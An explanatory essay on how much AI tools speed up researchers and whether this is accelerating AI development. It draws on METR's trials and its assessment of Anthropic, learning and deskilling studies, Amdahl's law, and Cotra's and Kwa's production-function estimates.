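Another method needs no control group. In a study published in February (METR, 2026), METR researcher Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and Deng divided that estimate by the time the staff spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

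Deng treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on the true gain, for several reasons. People use AI where they expect it to help. A researcher who codes four times faster for half the day and sits in meetings for the other half has an overall uplift of 2.5. In most of the 34 cases that Deng checked against human estimates, the model's time estimate was longer. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, which made up nearly half of the estimated hours in a sample of eight code changes by one person.

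The person with the highest average ratio, nearly 12, kept more than two agents running at once. The other six usually ran one, sometimes two, and had average ratios between about 2 and 6. This suggests that trials that test one task at a time miss part of the gain, although the extra tasks may be less valuable.

In May, METR (2026) illustrated the difference between time and value with an example. An engineer works eight hours a day, and a document and a code change each take an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still writes four documents a day but now makes eight code changes instead of four.

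- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%.

The gain in value lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much the extra code changes are worth. If a code change had taken five hours before AI and now took one, the two figures would be 67% and 200%. The gap therefore widens as AI gets better at some tasks and not others. METR calls jobs that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". The research group Epoch AI similarly calls its estimate of engineers' time savings an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

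One way to measure output is to count finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised the number of commits, the individual changes that developers record, by 180%. They raised the number of projects by 50% and releases of finished software by only 30%.

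The study was not a randomized trial, so the measured gains may partly reflect people adopting AI just as they start something ambitious. Demirer and colleagues checked for this bias by making the same comparison for coding tools without AI. They attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes. In their model, human effort and AI's output are poor substitutes for each other, so even an unlimited supply of code would produce only a limited rise in releases. Demand for the software is another limit. More new apps appeared in three of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

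These figures make it risky to infer a researcher's uplift from the amount of code. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies an uplift above 2 for its researchers, but some of his METR colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI.

### Why people overestimate the gain

In METR's spring 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents also thought that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, during the months when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The survey does not contradict the trial, because the two groups were different, but the developers in the trial also overestimated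 how much AI helped them.

People rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so to judge the difference AI makes, they have to imagine one of the two times. The developers in the first trial were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but this did not help them judge how much AI changed the time a task took. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6, with or without AI.

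Participants in Becker and colleagues' study may also have thought they were faster because the work felt easier, as some of them said that working with AI took less effort. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a trial with 52 programmers. Those with AI rated the task as easier than those without it, but they did not finish significantly sooner. Less effort does not shorten the task itself, but it is still a benefit and might let someone work longer or take on harder problems.

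The choice of tasks adds to the error. If people estimate how long everything they made last month would have taken without AI, they are estimating the uplift on the new tasks, which is the largest of METR's measures. A few people probably exaggerate as well. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

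Self-reports sometimes fall below other measures. When Deng asked several METR staff how much faster Claude Code had made them, all gave answers below the estimates from their transcripts. METR's staff also reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. The first trial may have taught them caution, or AI may help less with their work. Survey answers are therefore more useful for tracking the same people over time than for measuring the size of the gain.

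### Whether people become more able

All these measures compare people who have AI with people who do not. To find out whether AI makes someone more able, researchers have to take it away and test what the person can do alone.

Shen and Tamkin's trial, part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested how using AI affects what programmers learn. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more.

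How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
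| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Still, the programmers who asked only about concepts finished almost as fast as those who delegated everything. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, another sign that control groups have become hard to find.

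Larger trials outside programming have had similar results. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied mathematics classes at a high school. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions. The paper's first version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports nearly 1,000 participants. Practice scores rose by 48% for students with ordinary access to GPT-4 and by 127% for those with a version designed to protect learning. After losing access to the AI, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had never had it. The protective version at least partly prevented this harm.

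*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in adults after about ten minutes of using AI. In the first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 and some without, and then everyone did three more alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who solved very few of the first 12, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, based exclusion on a test taken before the AI was available. In that experiment, those who had used AI solved 71%, against 77% for the others, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

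Most of the remaining gap came from people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer or a skipped problem, so part of the effect may be a drop in effort rather than ability. The two are difficult to separate when someone has to work through a hard problem.

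Skilled professionals might be less vulnerable because they learned their trade before AI arrived, but the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

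That would be a serious loss, but the study was observational. The patients before and after differed in sex and use of sedation, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Hardly any of their gain remained after adjustment for differences between patients.

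The Norwegian study is the better test of how doctors perform when AI is taken away, since each doctor served as their own comparison. Its results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The studies used different AI systems and counted different growths, so both may be accurate for the clinics they covered. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study of trainees, even found that doctors who trained with AI later did better.

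Two experiments from August 2026 also produced conflicting results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI's help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm, and less educated participants kept a modest part of their gain. But its follow-up test came straight after the task and covered the same problem, so people could do well by remembering what they had just read.

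### Augmented output and augmented intelligence

On this evidence, AI usually increases people's output while they use it but leaves them with little or no extra ability when they work without it. Engelbart and Vinge had hoped for more. "Augmented intelligence" is still a fair name for what a person and an AI can do together, and the claim that such a pair is already superhuman does not depend on what the person can do alone. But the pair's gains are mostly in the AI and the work it has produced. If the loop speeds up, it will be mainly because the tools improve.

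Testing people after taking AI away is arguably the wrong way to judge their ability. Accountants aren't usually judged by their arithmetic without a spreadsheet, and a researcher at an AI company will rarely have to work without AI. Losing a skill that people no longer need doesn't weaken the claim that augmentation brings AGI sooner. People may also get better at using AI with practice, which a test without AI cannot detect, although Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

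The objection doesn't hold for skills that people still need when they work with AI. Someone has to notice when the AI's answer is wrong, and debugging suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial. If people get worse at finding mistakes, they will either spend longer checking or let more through. A mistake in a research result can waste far more time than AI saved, because other experiments may build on it.

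Today's senior researchers learned to program and run experiments before AI could do much of either. A stage of about five years, as in Cotra's guess, could rely largely on them, but a twenty-year stage would need new researchers who had learned their judgement while using AI. Two people can produce the same work with AI while only one of them learns from it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' records of AI use show people applying skills they already have, but not whether newcomers are acquiring those skills.

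Tests without AI can distinguish people who use AI to support their practice from those who use it as a replacement. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers, some of whom went on to supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds for those contests letting through the first group and excluding the second. An AI company could run a similar check by planting errors in AI-written experiments and comparing how many its newer and longer-serving researchers catch. To separate the effect of AI from that of experience, it would also have to randomly vary how much newcomers used AI while learning.

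## How faster researchers translate into faster AI progress

If AI made every researcher at a laboratory ten times faster at coding, the laboratory's models would not improve ten times as fast. Researchers do other work that AI may not speed up, and their experiments need time on the computing cluster. Part of the improvement also comes from larger training runs, which depend more on chips than on how fast anyone works.

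### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The formula now known as Amdahl's law applies to any job made up of fixed parts. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest goes at its old pace,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of a job ten times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI did that 80% instantly, the job would still go only 5 times faster, as in Licklider's diary calculation. Widening the share of work that AI can speed up often helps more than making AI faster. Doing 90% of the job ten times faster makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, a larger gain than doing 80% of it instantly.

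Suppose a code change at Anthropic takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If Claude cuts the writing to 24 minutes, the total time falls from 300 minutes to 84, and review's share of it rises from 20% to 71%. Even instant writing would then save only another 24 minutes, while halving the review time would save 30.

The volume of code adds to the problem. Anthropic reports a roughly eightfold increase, so an engineer who used to spend an eighth of the week on review would now need the whole week. The company's automated reviewer is meant to speed up this work. Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup for a given division of work, but a company can raise that limit by automating whichever task is holding up the others.

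### More ideas than scientists can test

Scientists in other fields face similar limits. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours leaves room for about a fifth more work.

But 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that for about 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps just over five. The survey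 recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, so the average saving across all scientists could be smaller.

When a backlog of untested ideas grows, extra ideas add little unless they are better than those already waiting, which they sometimes are. Google DeepMind gives the example of the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team spent most of a decade finding out how certain bacteria pass on their resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the team had published the result, Penadés described the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own hypothesis ranked first. Having that hypothesis at the start would have saved the team years, although they would still have had to test it. AI can therefore partly relieve a shortage of experiments by helping people choose better ones.

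Scientists do not necessarily use AI where their research is slowest. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing, and less for generating ideas and collecting data, which scientists in an accompanying survey rated as most important.

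The same summary describes an economic model in which today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and AI that did every non-physical step could raise it at most 15- or 16-fold. Anthropic's economists present these as scenarios, not forecasts. Under Amdahl's law, a sixteenfold limit would mean that about 6% of the work was not sped up.

### Labour and experiment compute

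AI research involves little physical work, but its experiments can occupy thousands of chips for days. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about how much advanced AI would speed up their field. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for computing power, so abundant labour would not speed up research enormously.

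Amdahl's law is too rigid for this situation because laboratories can partly trade labour for computing power. A researcher with more time can design a smaller experiment that answers the same question. With more chips, the researcher can try ten variants instead of working out which is best. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. A simple one, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, is

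research pace = labourᵃ × experiment compute¹⁻ᵃ

Here the research pace is the rate at which algorithms improve, and experiment compute is the computing power that a laboratory uses for tests rather than for the final training of its models. The exponents are elasticities. If *a* is 0.5 and compute stays the same, a 1% rise in labour makes research about 0.5% faster. Doubling labour makes research 1.4 times as fast, quadrupling it makes research twice as fast, and a tenfold rise makes research only 3.2 times as fast.

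### Cotra's calculation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards through this formula. Cotra started with METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, and asked how much AI would have had to speed up researchers to cause this.

The calculation treats capability as growing in step with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add up. Let *T* be the growth rate of training compute and *E* the ordinary growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, both on a logarithmic scale. If total growth doubles while *T* stays the same, algorithmic progress has to run *m* times faster, where

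T + mE = 2(T + E)

m = 2 + T/E

*m* is 2.5 if training compute ordinarily grows half as fast as efficiency, and 3 if the two grow equally fast. These values match the ends of Cotra's approximate range.

Cotra then assumed that labour and experiment compute are about equally important. With *a* at 0.5 and no unusual growth in experiment compute, labour has to grow by a factor of *m* squared, or 6.25 to 9. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, Cotra lowered the bottom of the range for *m* to 2, which widened the range for labour to 4 to 9 times.

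Diminishing returns raise the requirement further, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with another elasticity, the percentage change in the flow of new improvements when existing efficiency rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, constant research effort would keep efficiency growing at a constant rate. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1. If it were 0.6 in AI, each doubling of efficiency would cut the growth rate by about a quarter unless the laboratory put in more effort. Laboratories have been hiring people and buying chips, but only fast enough to sustain the old pace.

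Suppose that efficiency ordinarily grows 2.5-fold a year, that the elasticity is 0.6, and that algorithmic progress speeds up to 2.5 times its old pace. After six months, the laboratory has made fifteen months' worth of ordinary progress, but its staff and chips have grown by only six months' worth. The extra nine months of progress have made improvements about 32% harder to find than that growth in resources can offset. If labour alone makes up the difference, it has to rise by a further factor of 1.32², or about 1.7. The labour uplift needed to keep up the faster pace therefore rises from 6.25-fold to about 11-fold after six months, and to about 19-fold after a year.

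Cotra's own estimate is about 10, but she thinks a much higher or lower figure is plausible. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, as if they had ten working days for every day that passed outside. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people have to coordinate and rarely get ten times as much done. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people.

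Before diminishing returns build up, an uplift of 10 makes research 3.2 times faster but capability progress only 2.1 to 2.4 times faster.

The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. For any *a*, the necessary uplift is *m* raised to the power 1/*a*. This table leaves out diminishing returns.

| Weight of labour (*a*) | Uplift if algorithms improve 2 times faster | 2.5 times faster | 3 times faster |
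|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

The top row uses a weight that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested and Kwa adopts in his note on Anthropic's code. If experiments matter much more than labour, as Forethought's interviews suggest, the necessary uplift soon becomes hard to believe.

The starting figure is also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as about 1.3 to 3 times. With equal weights, the low end requires an uplift of 2 to 3 and the high end requires 16 to 25. The calculation also attributes the whole acceleration to AI. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, half as much extra labour would be enough.

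Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic staff informally report. This is weak confirmation, because people often overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Still, the two figures come from different kinds of evidence, and a reported uplift of 2 would have been hard to reconcile with AI doubling the pace of progress.

### Whether labour can replace compute

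The Cobb-Douglas formula fixes how easily one input can stand in for another, but labour and compute might be good substitutes, like butter and oil in a recipe, or strong complements, like nuts and bolts. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants the same research output at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Cobb-Douglas assumes that σ equals 1.

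A more general formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, allows for any value of σ:

research pace = (½ × labourʳ + ½ × computeʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose labour rises tenfold while compute stays the same. With σ at 1, research goes 3.2 times faster. With σ at 0.5, it goes 1.8 times faster, and no amount of labour could more than double the pace. With σ near 0, extra labour adds almost nothing, because compute limits every project.

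In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ by measuring how compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices from 2014 to 2024 provided 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The main model gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. At that value, a tenfold rise in labour would make research 4.6 times faster. A second model gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

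The two models give different results because compute is measured differently in each. In the main model it is measured in calculations, and the price of a calculation fell steeply during the period. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, so their use of it must have grown by more than its price fell. Companies behave this way when they can replace workers with a cheaper input.

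The second model counts experiments near the scale of the largest current models. If the price of a calculation halves but the largest models need four times as many calculations, an experiment at that scale costs twice as much. By this measure, the price of experiments rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as companies do when they have no good replacement for an expensive input.

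Neither result is secure. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second model, because it nearly fixes the number of large experiments a laboratory could run. The main model has better data, but adding training compute to its equation changed its estimate completely, which should not have happened if the model were right. The staff figures include people outside research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

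The right way to count compute probably depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If researchers can test an idea at a thousandth of full scale and trust the result, a fixed cluster supports a thousand times as many useful tests. AI that helped people extrapolate from small experiments, or choose better ones, would ease the compute bottleneck without adding chips. We can learn little about this effect from data from before 2025, since Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research in those years.

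Their estimates make a large difference to Cotra's calculation. At a σ of 2.58, an uplift of about 4.5 to 6 would make algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times faster. At a σ of 0.5, no uplift could do this. If AI did double the pace of progress at Anthropic, then either labour and compute are not such strong complements, or AI has also made each experiment more informative.

### What eight times as much code implies

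Kwa approached the researcher's uplift from the opposite direction, using the code that Anthropic's staff produce. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with code and other work as the inputs,

uplift = (growth in code)^(share of time once spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Amdahl's law describes the special case in which every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Half the work would then go at its old pace, so researchers could at most double their output of either. Since they merged eight times as much code, Kwa infers that the proportions are not fixed. Now that code is easier to write, researchers have used it to work differently, perhaps by running a larger set of tests instead of reasoning about which test to run.

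The estimate barely changes when Kwa varies how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), researchers would have moved much of their time to other tasks, so it would take a 23-fold increase in coding speed to explain the growth in code output. The time freed for other work would give an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute (σ = 3), researchers would spend 95% of their time coding, so a 4.2-fold increase in speed would explain the same growth, and the uplift would be 3.07. The two results are similar partly by coincidence, because the effects of σ nearly cancel when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to the actual figure.

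Kwa also considered a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. The uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

The estimate is more sensitive to the share of time that researchers once spent coding. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If the true share was a third, eight times as much code would imply an uplift of 2, and a smaller share would imply less.

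Lines of code may also overstate the growth in useful work. In METR's first trial, ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as wordy as before, Kwa's rough central figure, the version with important and unimportant code gives an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because output kept rising after AI was already writing most of the code.

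Some of the extra code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of every dependency in a project, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that the argument against fixed proportions assumes that no code is wasted and that researchers divide their time in the best way for research. They might instead code more because it has become more fun.

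Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, thinks these problems could combine. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single measure.

The estimate could also be too low. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster as well, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic has the data that would settle much of this uncertainty. Records of how researchers divide their time would help to show how well code substitutes for other work, and grading a sample of merged changes for their value to research would show how much of the extra code matters.

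Even if the uplift was 2.8, Anthropic's progress would have sped up by much less. With Greenblatt's weight for labour, that uplift makes research about 1.8 times faster. Adding the unchanged growth of training compute, as in Cotra's first step, makes capability progress about 1.4 to 1.5 times faster. Kwa's figure covers coding in the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra's covers all research work in the autumn. Both may be roughly right if AI's help grew quickly over the summer or extended well beyond code.

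## What company records show about the pace of AI research

Kwa's calculation and Cotra's both start from Anthropic's internal figures. People outside an AI company can time developers and count software releases, but they cannot see its unreleased models or how much computing power went into them. Anthropic has published some of its records and let METR examine many more. These records suggest that Anthropic's progress has sped up, while Google DeepMind reported in October that its own had not.

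### Code and staff estimates at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company previewed its Claude Code agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the company cannot trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining code came from automatic tools.

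The amount of code each engineer merged stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked for longer on their own. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% was still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024, so only a small part of Claude's code can have replaced code that people would have written.

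Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Code output has also risen sharply outside the AI laboratories. GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. Most of the people who made those commits do not build AI models, so a rise in code is by itself weak evidence of how fast models improve.

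The median estimate in the March poll of 130 research staff was a fourfold uplift. The poll left out the quick extra jobs that inflate many such estimates, but its wording did not correct for overconfidence. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt says it is very unlikely that AI was as useful as having technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times faster.

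By October, staff estimated the gain from the company's best internal model at about twelvefold. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this average came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. The two polls used different methods, so the rise from four to twelve does not reliably show how quickly AI's help grew.

Anthropic runs a more controlled test on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speedup of real training, because they depend on how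 much the starting code can be improved.

These figures measure the work that goes into AI research, so a company could score well on all of them without its models improving any faster than before.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the rate of improvement. According to Bot Mutiny, it assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to study Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data that Anthropic offered, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, the computing power used in each kind of training, and the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds data on staffing and employee surveys to the list.

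Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI for the work. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one that a computer or a language model can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

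The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a passage from the assessment in which METR says there was as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

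The unreleased models matter a great deal to this estimate because only models that come after a jump can show whether the pace has changed. From the public models alone, someone can argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year. If a company gains an extra 10 points from one unusually large model, its progress appears to double that year, but the next year's gain is 10 points again. If the pace has doubled, the gain is 20 points in both years.

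METR had scores for such models and dated each one to when most employees could use it. Their scores made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz says the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card, the document Anthropic publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

### How much the estimate depends on the method

The published figures give a much less settled picture than "twice as fast" suggests.

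| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the way the scale is built, which can matter more. According to Brinsa, the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about the distribution of task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

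The assumption matters because an index has to convert the number of tasks solved into distance on a scale. Suppose a new model solves 30 more tasks out of 100 than the previous one. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the new model has moved a long way up the scale. But if those 30 tasks were all only slightly too hard for the old model, a small improvement was enough to solve them. At the bottom of the range, Anthropic has barely sped up, so the benchmarks alone do not establish that its pace has doubled. METR's confidence comes partly from evidence the public cannot see.

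The figure of 1.4 has a different problem, which is that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, so whatever came afterwards looks faster. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison across companies misleading.

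The lower figure may be more useful for estimating when AGI will arrive. If Anthropic spent part of the year catching up with methods its competitors already had, its own progress sped up more than the field's did.

The evidence also covers only well-specified tasks. AI research includes plenty of these, but also plenty of open-ended work, where it is hard even to say what a good answer would be. Models could improve twice as fast on work that a computer can grade and much less on open-ended work.

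### What caused the acceleration

Anthropic could have improved its models faster simply by training them with more computing power. METR said it could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and it had the records to check. The size of the change that would have been necessary makes this easier to believe. With *T* and *E* as the ordinary growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling total growth while *E* stayed the same would require compute to grow at a rate of

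2(T + E) − E = 2T + E

That is three times the old rate if *T* and *E* were equal, and four times if *T* was half of *E*. A laboratory whose training compute normally grew fourfold a year would have had to increase it 64- to 256-fold in one year. Even an acceleration of 1.4 would have required about 12 to 21 times as much compute. Increases that large would be easy to see in a company's records.

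Even with training compute ruled out, AI may not explain the whole speedup, because Anthropic also hired people. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

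METR estimates, subjectively and with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has risen to 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate. If the pace has risen only to 1.4 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.3 of the extra 0.4.

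The most specific challenge to that estimate concerns compute used for experiments, not training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy them more experiment compute because they can make better use of it. If Anthropic did so, the added compute accounts for part of the acceleration.

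Tadepalli uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour. If AI quadruples effective labour and the company quadruples its experiment compute to match, research goes 4 times faster. Labour alone would make it about 2.1 times faster, which is 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If that 55% applies to the four fifths of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, AI's share falls to 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that it is below half.

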